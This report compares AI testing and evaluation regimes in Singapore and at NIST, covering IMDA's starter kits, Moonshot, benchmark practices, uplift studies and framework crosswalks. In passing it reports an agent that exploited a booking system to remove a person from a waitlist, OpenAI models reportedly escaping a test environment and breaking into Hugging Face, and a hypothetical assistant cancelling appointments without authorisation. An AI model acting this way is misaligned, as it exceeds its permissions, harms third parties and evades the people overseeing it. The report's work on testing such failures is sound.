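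IMDA and the foundation were also working towards paying part of the testing fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. This makes sense for a government trying to build a domestic industry, but it would give a company a reason to repeat in Singapore a test that a London firm has already done.

### The Starter Kit for applications

IMDA drew on the pilot, and on comments from more than 60 companies, for the Starter Kit that it published in January 2026. The kit is a voluntary guide to testing applications built on large language models, or LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots. It covers five risks:

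- *Hallucination and inaccuracy:* the application gives wrong or invented information.
- *Bias in decision making:* its decisions are systematically unfair to some groups.
- *Undesirable content:* it produces material that is harmful, illegal or against the organisation's policies.
- *Data leakage:* it reveals sensitive information.
- *Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:* an attacker can override its safeguards with specially written input.

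An earlier version covered only four, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* shows. Bias in decision making was the addition.

To choose tests, a developer lists what people will use the application for, checks which of the five risks could arise in each use, and judges whether a failure would matter. IMDA works through the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. Inaccuracy matters in both uses, and bias also matters in the second because the chatbot might recommend less care for some groups. IMDA suggests that leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less, since the chatbot is for internal use.

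The hospital assistant from earlier sections is also for internal use. A Singapore team that followed this example might run only the small, simple leak test that IMDA recommends for minor risks, whereas the British firm made 500 attempts. Running only the small test would be a mistake if the hospital worried about nurses looking up their neighbours. Some testers in the pilot attacked internal applications, where a malicious employee could do serious harm.

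IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with a larger number of unusual cases when the stakes are higher. Tests of this size can find common faults but may miss rare ones. Suppose the hospital assistant's true leak rate is 1.2 per cent. A test with 50 prompts would show no leaks about 55 per cent of the time, and one with 200 prompts would show none about 9 per cent of the time.

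IMDA repeats a claim from the pilot report that roughly 10,000 prompts are needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. The claim appeared there in an article by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. It is wrong. If each prompt has the same independent chance of failing, the tester needs about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63 per cent, so a company that relied on the published figure would be far too confident in a test that found no failures.

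**Scoring.** The right method depends on the kind of answer. For multiple-choice questions, a program can check for an exact match. For a sentence or two, the tester usually needs a method that recognises the same meaning in different words. IMDA suggests splitting longer answers into separate claims and calculating two figures:

- *Precision* is the share of the application's claims that are correct.
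- *Completeness* is the share of the expected claims that the application got right.

If the assistant lists five medicines for a patient who takes eight, and four of the five are correct, its precision is 80 per cent and its completeness is 50 per cent. A nurse checking whether a new drug is safe to add would care most about completeness.

IMDA recommends that people check a sample of any automated scoring, because a judge model can score answers incorrectly or inconsistently. It also recommends repeating tests and looking at the best and worst runs as well as the average. If the final answers are poor or the stakes are high, testers should examine the parts of the application separately, much as Softserve did at the hospital.

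Each organisation sets its own pass mark, preferably before testing so that it can't adjust the mark to fit the results. For illegal content and the gravest harms, IMDA advises a "hard gate" of zero failures on the test set. For other risks, an organisation might require the application to do at least as well as a human, a rival product, the previous version or the underlying model.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95 per cent safe responses. An application tested on all 1,600 could give 80 unsafe responses and still meet the threshold, though a single failure on something like harmful medical advice would require investigation.

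IMDA also lets organisations revise a threshold after testing. They may lower it for a good reason, such as a new safeguard later in the process. This is reasonable engineering, but a regulator abroad would need to see both thresholds and the reason for the change.

For socially harmful or illegal content in a Western context, IMDA points developers to the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons. It is building separate test sets for Singapore and for ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These are needed because a chatbot that passed a British content test could easily fail one in Malaysia. In late 2024, IMDA ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs AI red-teaming events, in which experts from nine Asian countries probed models in their own languages. They found cultural bias even in ordinary use. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in situations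 involving caregiving.

Singapore also wants to spread its methods. In April 2026, IMDA and the government agency Enterprise Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne.

### Running the tests with Moonshot

Developers can run many of these tests with Project Moonshot, a free, open-source toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation. Moonshot combines standard question sets with red teaming and can test both models and applications. The first public version came out on 31 May 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024).

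The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how to test for data disclosure. The tester connects Moonshot to the application and selects a "cookbook", a ready-made bundle of tests. The tester then sets up a judge model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in the example) and chooses how many prompts to send. Moonshot sends the prompts, uses the judge model to assess the replies and gives an overall grade from A to E. The tester can also download a detailed file.

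The grade is convenient for a manager but leaves out much of what a foreign regulator would want to know. An A from 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A from 500, and a stricter judge model might have led to a B. Moonshot comes with a judge for AILuminate that, according to IMDA, misses fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives IMDA considered, but users can replace this judge. Anyone relying on a Moonshot result abroad should ask for the detailed file and the settings.

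### Testing what an agent does along the way

Scoring the final answer works badly for agents. In one recent case, someone in Australia asked an AI agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the agent had followed the request could have missed the problem.

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited this case on 14 October 2026 when launching the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the guide's four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

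Suppose the hospital now lets its assistant book appointments. The team might start with the risk that the assistant will cancel one patient's appointment to make room for another, then design a test in which a patient needs an urgent slot and the clinic is full. If the assistant reports that it has found a slot, the team checks the log of its actions for a cancellation that nobody authorised. After launch, the team watches for the same behaviour and repeats the test whenever the model or the booking system changes.

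According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026), testers check which tools the agent used during the task, what information it opened, what it decided, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

This depends on detailed traces of what happened inside the application, which four pairings in the 2025 pilot lacked. Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent, so IMDA learned relatively little about agents from it. For the new guide, IMDA also drew on the Sandbox, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At the same event, IMDA announced the first five testing firms accredited by the AI Verify Foundation.

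Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and plans to promote international standards and common tools for testing AI agents across the region, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

### Frontier models and the memoranda with developers

Singapore does some testing of models themselves, mainly through its AI Safety Institute. The institute has worked with UK AISI under a memorandum that the two governments signed in November 2024. Teo's ministry, MDDI, announced the memorandum in *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*. To test a model before release, the institute needs the developer's cooperation, and the leading developers are foreign.

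IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. The two agreed to develop ways of testing models together, including how safely models behave in different languages, and to share information on good practice (Lee, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026). TechNode Global reports that they will also research agents together and develop a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models.

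The framework does not itself provide access. Lee describes the two sides as exploring ways to obtain it, a few months after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected firms because of the model's hacking ability. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. But Microsoft has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. It also has similar agreements with UK AISI and CAISI, which could make it easier for the three governments to compare methods.

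Anthropic signed its own memorandum, with MDDI, on 14 October. It pledged to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models for safety and security, according to Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety and security*. The memorandum also covers skills and responsible adoption. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. He also said the company would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the timing to Anthropic.

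The companies and Singapore have made modest and largely similar commitments to talk, share methods and do research. The announced terms do not guarantee the institute a chance to test a new model from Anthropic, for example, before its release. The memoranda may still help the institute's staff learn how developers run their own evaluations.

### Does this approach go too easy on firms?

Critics of Singapore's approach can point out that a firm decides whether to take part, which risks to test and what counts as a pass. It usually picks its own tester, and the AI Verify Foundation advertises the Sandbox to testing firms as a way to meet potential customers, so a tester has some reason not to upset the company it is examining. Large AI companies also helped shape the guidance on agents.

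The government also has money at stake. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to Koh. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to Singapore in a separate memorandum on applied AI, according to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. A foreign regulator would have reason to ask how the government separates its roles as investor, host and evaluator, although none of this is evidence that anyone made a test easier.

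The best defence of voluntary testing is that it gives outsiders access to systems they would not otherwise see. Banks and hospitals let specialist firms attack applications that were already in use, and some then described their methods in public. They would probably have refused if the results had gone to a regulator. Companies also have their own reasons to want a thorough test. If an airport's chatbot misleads travellers, for example, they will complain even if the tester missed the problem. Existing law also still applies to a company that passes every test it has set itself.

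This defence is stronger for a learning exercise than for evidence that other people will rely on. A harsh test helps a company that wants to improve its chatbot, but a company that wants to reassure a customer benefits from a good score. Singapore's programmes serve both kinds of company, and the published case studies don't show which kind took part. Firms with weak products may also have stayed away.

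Keeping all the results confidential does more damage in Singapore than making the tests voluntary. Britain's government testing is also voluntary, but UK AISI publishes some findings, including that its experts broke the safeguards of every system they tested. Sandbox participants already have to publish how they set their thresholds. If the AI Verify Foundation also published how many applications missed those thresholds on the first attempt, without naming companies, outsiders could start to judge whether the tests were too easy.

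## NIST: risk management guidance, testing practices and government test programmes

NIST is a measurement laboratory within the US Department of Commerce. Congress has given it research to do, but it can't approve or ban an AI product or fine its maker. In a draft plan for measuring AI, NIST describes a statutory duty to work on data standards, best practices and testing methods. NIST resembles Britain's NPL, except that it also houses the American counterpart of UK AISI.

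A company that claims to "follow NIST" could mean several things. Its managers may use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its testers may follow NIST's draft advice on benchmarks, or NIST may have tested its model. A buyer in Singapore should ask which, because use of the framework is mainly evidence about the company's procedures.

Two parts of NIST do most of this work. The Information Technology Laboratory maintains the framework and runs a series of technology tests. CAISSI, called CAISI until this autumn, tests frontier models and writes guidance on how to evaluate them. NIST used to distinguish the two parts' documents by number, reserving "AI 100" for reports, "AI 200" for guides and "AI 800" for the testing centre.

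### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the framework in January 2023 as AI 100-1. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI, and it divides the work into four functions:

- *Govern:* the organisation sets its policies and decides who answers for AI risks. The other three functions depend on this one.
- *Map:* staff work out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
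- *Measure:* they test the system for those risks and keep track of them.
- *Manage:* they decide which risks to act on and what to do, which can include switching the system off.

Under Measure, an organisation picks methods and metrics for its most serious risks, and records any risk that it can't or won't measure. It then evaluates the system for seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair. After launch, the organisation keeps tracking the risks and periodically checks whether its measurements are useful.

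A hospital that followed the framework for its AI assistant would probably measure data leaks, among other things. It would record its test data and tools, test under conditions like those on the wards, and involve someone who hadn't built the assistant. But the framework doesn't specify whether the hospital should make 50 attempts or 500, or whether six leaks are too many.

NIST deliberately set no pass marks in its AI Risk Management Framework. The same framework has to serve a film recommender and a sepsis alarm, and NIST's position is that tolerable risk depends on the use, the law and the organisation. A pass mark would also need somebody to enforce it. Nobody can currently fail the framework, and NIST issues no certificate for it, so a company's announcement of "alignment" is a self-declaration. The framework's main contribution to acceptance abroad is shared vocabulary, the lowest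 of the five levels.

Since 2023, NIST has added to the framework with "profiles" that adapt it to a technology or sector. It published one for generative AI in July 2024. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page renamed and updated this September, lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A report by NIST (2025) still cited version 1.0 that November, and the agency was still building new guidance on the framework in August 2026.

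### AI 800-2: how to run a benchmark

The framework tells organisations to measure, and the draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to do so properly. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and in an automated benchmark, software scores the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every need but recommends them for organisations short of time, expertise or money. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff but hopes that people who buy AI will benefit from better reports.

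The practices fall into three stages. Suppose the hospital's contractor is choosing between two models, A and B, for the assistant.

**Setting the objective and choosing a benchmark.** The contractor first writes down a question specific enough to test, such as "Which model more often gives nurses the right drug dose?" rather than "Which model is better at medicine?" It then pays pharmacists to write 200 new questions instead of using a public set of medical exam questions. Nurses don't ask exam questions, and both models may have seen the answers in training, a problem testers call contamination.

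**Designing and running the test.** CAISI gives four principles for designing the evaluation protocol: comparability, similarity to real use, control of costs, and performance optimisation, its term for capability elicitation. These can conflict. Identical instructions give a cleaner comparison between A and B, but B might do better with instructions written for it. The contractor uses identical instructions, gives both models the drug list that nurses have, and asks each question once to save money. It records all these settings.

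At first, A scores 81 per cent and B scores 84. CAISI also wants evaluators to debug their tests, so the contractor reads the answers marked wrong. It finds that the scoring program rejected "0.5 g" whenever the answer key had "500 mg", and Model A tends to write doses in grams. Once the contractor fixes the fault, A leads with 88 per cent to B's 85.

**Analysing and reporting the results.** The gap is now six questions out of 200, which could easily be luck. CAISI identifies two sources of chance here. A model may answer the same question differently next time, and another set of 200 questions would have given somewhat different scores. A's true rate on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 92 per cent. (A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, offers more refined statistics.)

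The contractor should then share the settings, give results for individual questions as well as the total, and consider releasing the models' transcripts. It should also claim only what the test supports. For example, it could fairly say that a model answered 88 per cent of its dose questions correctly, but not that the model is safe for nurses to use.

A foreign hospital with this report could immediately see whether the drug list resembled its own, and could ask for the 200 questions and rerun them. This makes the report much more useful than a score alone. But CAISI lets evaluators choose the benchmark, so two firms could follow every practice and still measure different things.

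AI 800-2 is apparently still a draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. In July the Network (NAAIMES, 2026) published its own practices for automated evaluations and referred readers to AI 800-2 by that number. NIST has since begun to put its AI documents in a new series, SP 2400, but doesn't seem to have moved AI 800-2.

### The Princeton researchers on reliability

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, but some commenters have published their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's structure. Its main complaint is that the draft concentrates on what a model can do and neglects how reliably the model does it, even though NIST's own framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other characteristics.

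The researchers are most concerned about agents. Two agents might each complete 70 of 100 hospital tasks in a single run. If the first always fails at the same 30 tasks, the hospital can give those to people. If the second has a 70 per cent chance of completing any task on any attempt, then over five runs it would complete only about 17 of the tasks all five times. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish the two.

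Consistency of this kind is one of four dimensions of reliability that the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The others are:

- *robustness*, whether the agent copes when conditions change;
- *predictability*, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail; and
- *safety*, how much harm its failures do.

They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had improved only slightly. The agents often handled real faults such as connection timeouts well, but had trouble when a request was reworded. Most could not tell which tasks they would complete and which they would get wrong.

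Mistakes in a benchmark affected reliability scores more than accuracy scores. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, had some wrong answers in its key, so an agent that solved one of those tasks and was rightly confident looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. The contractor's trouble with grams would have had a similar effect.

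The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times (they use five), reword the prompts, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They also want reports to distinguish between an AI that helps a person and one that acts alone. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough to help a person but not to act alone.

CAISI could reply that the draft already deals with much of this. The draft lists the number of trials as a setting that evaluators choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. Five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, and a small firm may learn more by spending the money on more questions. Newer models may also do better, and the researchers, who are promoting their own metrics, describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

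Even so, the researchers have the better argument about agents. If the hospital's assistant can cancel appointments, managers need to know whether it fails on a few recognisable tasks or at random, and they can't learn that by asking it more questions once each. The Network seems to share some of this concern. It left agents out of its July practices because they raise further questions, including about reliability, and for those it referred readers to AI 800-2 and to work by Stephan Rabanser, the Princeton study's lead author.

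### The civil rights groups on what to measure

Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations raised a different concern in a letter from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried the draft guidance out on a real question, whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas according to race. The groups conclude that the most important decisions come at the start, because an evaluation can follow good practice at every later stage and still miss discrimination if nobody set out to look for it. Existing benchmarks were not designed to find this sort of steering, so an evaluator could not simply pick a suitable one.

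NFHA used automated scoring in the trial, but people who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. Another difficulty was that the developer of a judge model may withdraw it, which would prevent a foreign regulator, or anyone else, from repeating the same evaluation a year later.

The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing and healthcare to test for disparate treatment, where a system gives different outputs for identical inputs because of a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, where outcomes differ between demographic groups. These tests are similar to the perturbation and parity tests in Singapore's Starter Kit. The groups also ask for separate results for each protected group, monitoring after launch, stricter standards for high-stakes uses, and advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm.

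The groups' letter asks NIST to "require" some measures and make some assessments mandatory, which doesn't suit AI 800-2, a voluntary document that NIST could not enforce. A recommendation to check for discrimination where the stakes are high would fit easily, but it may be unwelcome to an administration that wanted references to diversity removed from the main framework.

If the final version leaves the subject out, a foreign regulator worried about discrimination will find more practical help in Singapore's guidance. CAISI is not publishing the comments, so the final version may be the first public sign of what CAISI thought of either letter.

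### TEVV-Athlon: an assessment made to measure

Benchmarks are a poor way to find out whether an AI product benefits its owner. NIST offered a method for doing so on 7 August 2026 in another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It sets out four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, and applies to any kind of AI, from a statistical model to an agent. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the AI Risk Management Framework calls for. "-Athlon" refers to the set of events the system goes through, as an athlete does in a decathlon.

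According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the stages are "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". The hospital might go through them like this:

1. It states its goal, which is to save nurses time without putting patients at risk, and organises the evaluation around it.
2. It defines what it will measure, say minutes saved per shift and errors that nurses fail to notice. It then constructs the assessment from what NIST calls Events and Tools. An Event could be a simulated shift with twelve nurses, and a Tool could be a program that analyses the assistant's logs.
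3. It runs the Events and collects the data. NIST groups these into "Blocks", which relate to the concepts that the hospital wants to measure.
4. It puts the findings together and questions them. If the fastest nurses are also the ones who stopped checking the assistant's answers, the time saved is not good news.

Corporate Compliance Insights warns companies against treating the result as proof that a system has "passed TEVV". A TEVV-Athlon is meant to find out what the organisation needs to know about its own use of the system, so it is valuable to the hospital that designed it but hard for anybody else to use. A hospital in Singapore with other goals would build other Events, and the two sets of results would not be comparable. The Singapore hospital could still learn from the design, much as companies learn from the published case studies in Singapore's sandbox.

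NIST took comments until 6 October. Among other things, it asked how people define and use the words testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Since NIST had to ask, testers in other countries can't assume that they mean the same things by these words.

### AITE: the same hidden test for every model

NIST itself sets the test in its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which it launched in late July 2026 for developers who volunteer their models. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency supplies common data, metrics and scoring, and keeps the data "blind" so that no developer can train a model on it.

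The first tasks are narrow, covering images of quantum dots (tiny structures used in quantum research), genomics data and events in videos. They suit large vision language models, which take in pictures and text. NIST plans to add other subjects and types of AI.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes two ways to take part in the programme. A researcher with original data can give NIST a dataset and a task, and NIST will run leading models on the task and report how they compare. A developer can submit a model and see how it does across all the tasks. NIST is accepting only a few outside models and tasks in the first of four phases, while it refines its procedures.

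When one laboratory puts the same hidden questions to every model and scores them all in the same way, differences between the scores are much more likely to reflect the models than when two private firms use their own prompts. AITE comes closer than most of NIST's AI work to the laboratory testing of products such as kettles, though it has no pass mark. NIST warns that good results on so few tasks don't predict performance elsewhere. A score on quantum dots, for example, would be of almost no use to a foreign hospital choosing an assistant. NIST also warns that publishing a score doesn't amount to government approval.

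The secrecy also prevents a laboratory in London from repeating the test, because it isn't allowed to see the questions. Hiding the data stops a model from memorising the answers in training, but doesn't by itself stop a capable agent from looking for them during the test. PYMNTS notes that the launch followed reports of OpenAI models escaping a test environment and breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

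### Uplift: measuring what people can do with AI

CAISI said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. One draft, SP 2400-801, followed on 24 November 2026. It covers how much an AI system helps people perform tasks, a subject UK AISI also studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, with comments open until 22 February.

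CAISSI had already approached the subject at lower cost. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from the research partnership it began with the centre in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

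Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a model could give a novice. But DualChem measures the quality of a model's answers without testing what novices can do with them.

Another problem is that the results of uplift studies depend on what the comparison group can use. FedScoop describes uplift as the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. In UK AISI's studies, the comparison group can use a search engine. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices can complete a task unaided, 25 per cent with a search engine and 40 per cent with an AI model. The same performance would count as an uplift of 30 percentage points by FedScoop's description and 15 by UK AISI's method.

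FedScoop's wording is a journalist's and doesn't bind CAISI, but two governments could easily publish "uplift" figures that differ by a factor of two for this reason alone. The figures could differ further if one government recruited biology graduates and the other recruited office workers, or if one gave participants a day and the other a month. An agreed way to choose and describe the comparison group would help foreign readers more than greater numerical precision in the result.

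### From "AI" to "SI"

The "SI" in that title stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. NIST is part of that branch, so it now uses "SI" instead of "AI" in new documents.

The new term covers the same systems as the old one. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines superintelligence (SI) as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This definition includes a bank's loan-scoring program. In the industry, "superintelligence" normally means something that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. A British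 official who reads "SI-driven uplift" could therefore reasonably conclude that the guidance is about future systems and ignore it.

Usage within the United States is mixed. Some federal departments use both terms on one page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". NIST's "Super intelligence" page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

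One NIST report exists to give people who work on attacks against AI a common language. Its 2025 edition was NIST AI 100-2. The new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is numbered SP 2400-102. Its summary refers to "SI systems", though its keywords still include "artificial intelligence". A British contract that cites the old number would point to the old edition, and a search for "AI systems" could miss the new one.

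This is unfortunate because NIST, in its plan for global work on AI standards, called agreement on concepts and terminology essential if evaluation methods are to work together. The damage so far is modest, because a foreign reader who knows about the order can read "SI" as "AI" without losing any meaning. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise describes a terminology challenge that leaves legal definitions unchanged for now.

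That could change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If the definition kept the current scope, the new name would remain a nuisance. If it covered only the most capable systems, NIST's guidance might no longer apply to the hospital's assistant, and American and British documents that appeared to cover the same products would cover different ones.

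### The three approaches side by side

| | United Kingdom | Singapore | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object assessed** | Frontier models (UK AISI); products and management systems (private firms) | Mainly applications; some models | Organisations' procedures (the framework); models (AITE and CAISSI); systems in use (TEVV-Athlon) |
| **Who tests** | UK AISI or a private assurance firm | The company or a specialist testing firm; the AI Safety Institute for some models | The company or its chosen tester, using NIST's guidance; NIST itself in AITE and CAISSI's tests |
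| **Legal force** | Voluntary, though existing sector laws apply | Voluntary, though existing laws apply | Voluntary; NIST has no power to enforce its guidance |
| **Output** | Findings for developers, public summaries, testing software and private assurance reports | Test reports, often confidential, plus public case studies, guides and software | Guidance, mostly still in draft, and test scores; no certificate or approval |

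## Mapping one framework to another: AI Verify and the NIST framework

A company that sells an AI product in both Singapore and the United States may want to show that it follows both AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. AI Verify is organized into eleven principles, but NIST's framework is organized into four functions. A crosswalk is a table that lists the items of one framework beside the corresponding items of the other, so companies don't have to match them themselves.

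IMDA and NIST published their joint mapping in October 2023. It was the first either government had completed with another, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that NIST was still holding public working groups on its framework when Singapore released AI Verify in 2022, and that the two agencies began cooperating at that point.

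### How to read the 2023 crosswalk

The crosswalk that NIST (2023) published has two columns. The left column describes the 19 categories into which NIST divides its four functions. The right column lists AI Verify items by number only. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* (2024) adds the text of each item, so readers can judge the matches.

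Under Govern 2, for example, an organisation makes particular people responsible for AI risks and gives them the training and authority to deal with them. The crosswalk lists six AI Verify items for this category:

| AI Verify item | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Accountability 9.1 | Clear roles and responsibilities for using AI |
| Accountability 9.3.1 | Access to code, data and systems that depends on a person's role |
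| Human Agency and Oversight 10.1 | Training and tools for people who use, review or sponsor the system |
| Security 5.1 | A competent team |
| Data Governance 8.4 | A team that is competent in data governance |
| Data Governance 8.1.1 | Checks on the quality of the data |

Accountability 9.1 is a close match. A document that names the people responsible for the hospital assistant would serve for both frameworks. Data Governance 8.1.1 is a much looser match, because a company can have excellent data without anyone in charge. The crosswalk has no grades or symbols to show that one match is closer than the other.

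The crosswalk shows when only some of the items under an AI Verify principle are relevant. It lists Robustness 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 6.5 under Measure 2, which covers evaluating AI systems for the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Robustness 6.4, on having a way to decide when a system has changed enough to need a new review, is instead under Measure 3, which covers tracking risks over time. IMDA and NIST also marked the relevance of individual processes. "Accountability 9.1" means that every process under 9.1 is relevant, while "Accountability 9.1.2" means that only that process is.

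The crosswalk has no similar way to show that AI Verify covers only part of a NIST category. The four robustness items under Measure 2 are looking after data, considering what could make the system inaccurate, considering whether using the system could undermine the assumptions behind its training, and planning for attacks. A company could do all four without running a robustness test. AI Verify's software did include technical tests, but the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the crosswalk left them out because NIST had no testing toolkit to match them with.

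Some parts of NIST's framework had no counterpart in AI Verify. Six rows cite items numbered 12.1 to 12.6, under a twelfth heading called "Organisational Considerations". For example, Govern 1, on an organisation's policies for AI risk, lists 12.1. The Future of Privacy Forum printed only "In development" beside each of the six numbers. IMDA had apparently noticed these gaps in AI Verify and reserved numbers for them.

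The table is also more useful to a company that has completed AI Verify, which can go down NIST's categories and see where it already has something to show. A company that starts from NIST's framework has to search the right-hand column for AI Verify items, and it could miss items such as Security 5.2, which doesn't appear in any row.

### Later crosswalks

In May 2025 IMDA updated AI Verify for generative AI and released a crosswalk to NIST's generative AI profile. This table, on the website of NIST (2025), is much more detailed than the first. It matches each of more than 200 suggested actions to at least one AI Verify process and, unlike the first, includes technical tests.

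However, the crosswalk includes nothing from AI Verify's reproducibility principle. A company could carry out every action in NIST's profile and still not know from the crosswalk whether it had met AI Verify's requests for version control and logs of the system's answers. Those records would help a foreign buyer check that the version on sale is the one that was tested.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but maps only the controls in the standard's Annex A, such as those on data quality and suppliers. It leaves out the main clauses, including 6.1.2 on AI risk assessment. Microsoft supplied NIST with a crosswalk between the same standard and NIST's framework that does include clause 6.1.2. A company preparing for certification would therefore need more than the AI Verify table.

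The older crosswalks are also out of date. *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, renumbered many items. Robustness 6.1 used to concern data quality and is now a technical test. Accountability 9.1 used to concern roles and responsibilities, which are now under 9.5. Someone who looked up the old numbers in the new edition could easily match the wrong items. Three rows of the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk cite only "Organisational Considerations", a heading the 2025 edition doesn't have.

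### No British crosswalk

There seems to be no official crosswalk between a British framework and either AI Verify or NIST's framework. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists mappings from Japan's AI Safety Institute and a Korean technology association, among others, but none from Britain. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page lists four documents that AI Verify maps to: NIST's framework, its generative AI profile, ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. AI Verify cites some British guidance for companies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on supply chains, but only as a useful reference.

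One reason may be that Britain has less to map. UK AISI tests models and doesn't publish a checklist for companies. The Central Digital and Data Office's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) introduced a better candidate, the government's framework for testing AI in the public sector. Like AI Verify, it has eleven principles, but they concern how to test, such as designing tests that suit the context. A mapping would most naturally start with the framework's list of quality attributes, which includes fairness, explainability and robustness.

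For now, a British company could use ISO/IEC 42001 as an intermediate step, since both AI Verify and the NIST framework have crosswalks to it. But the company would then have to rely on two sets of loose matches instead of one.

### Can a company comply once?

Official claims for the crosswalks have been ambitious. The AI Verify Foundation said the 2023 table would let companies use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said the 2025 mapping would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries, according to the foundation's *News* page.

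The strongest version of this idea is that a company could do the work once and use it in both places. That would require three things:

1. Matched items ask for the same thing.
2. Evidence that meets one item also meets the other.
3. The customer or authority on the other side accepts the match.

The matched items in AI Verify and the NIST framework have similar requirements for roles and responsibilities, but some other matches are weak. Govern 3 is about diversity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. One of the AI Verify items matched to it, Human Agency and Oversight 10.2.3, calls for software that detects unusual inputs to a model. The closest item on staffing calls for a committee drawn from data science, technology, risk and product teams. A company could meet every AI Verify item matched to Govern 3 without considering who it hires.

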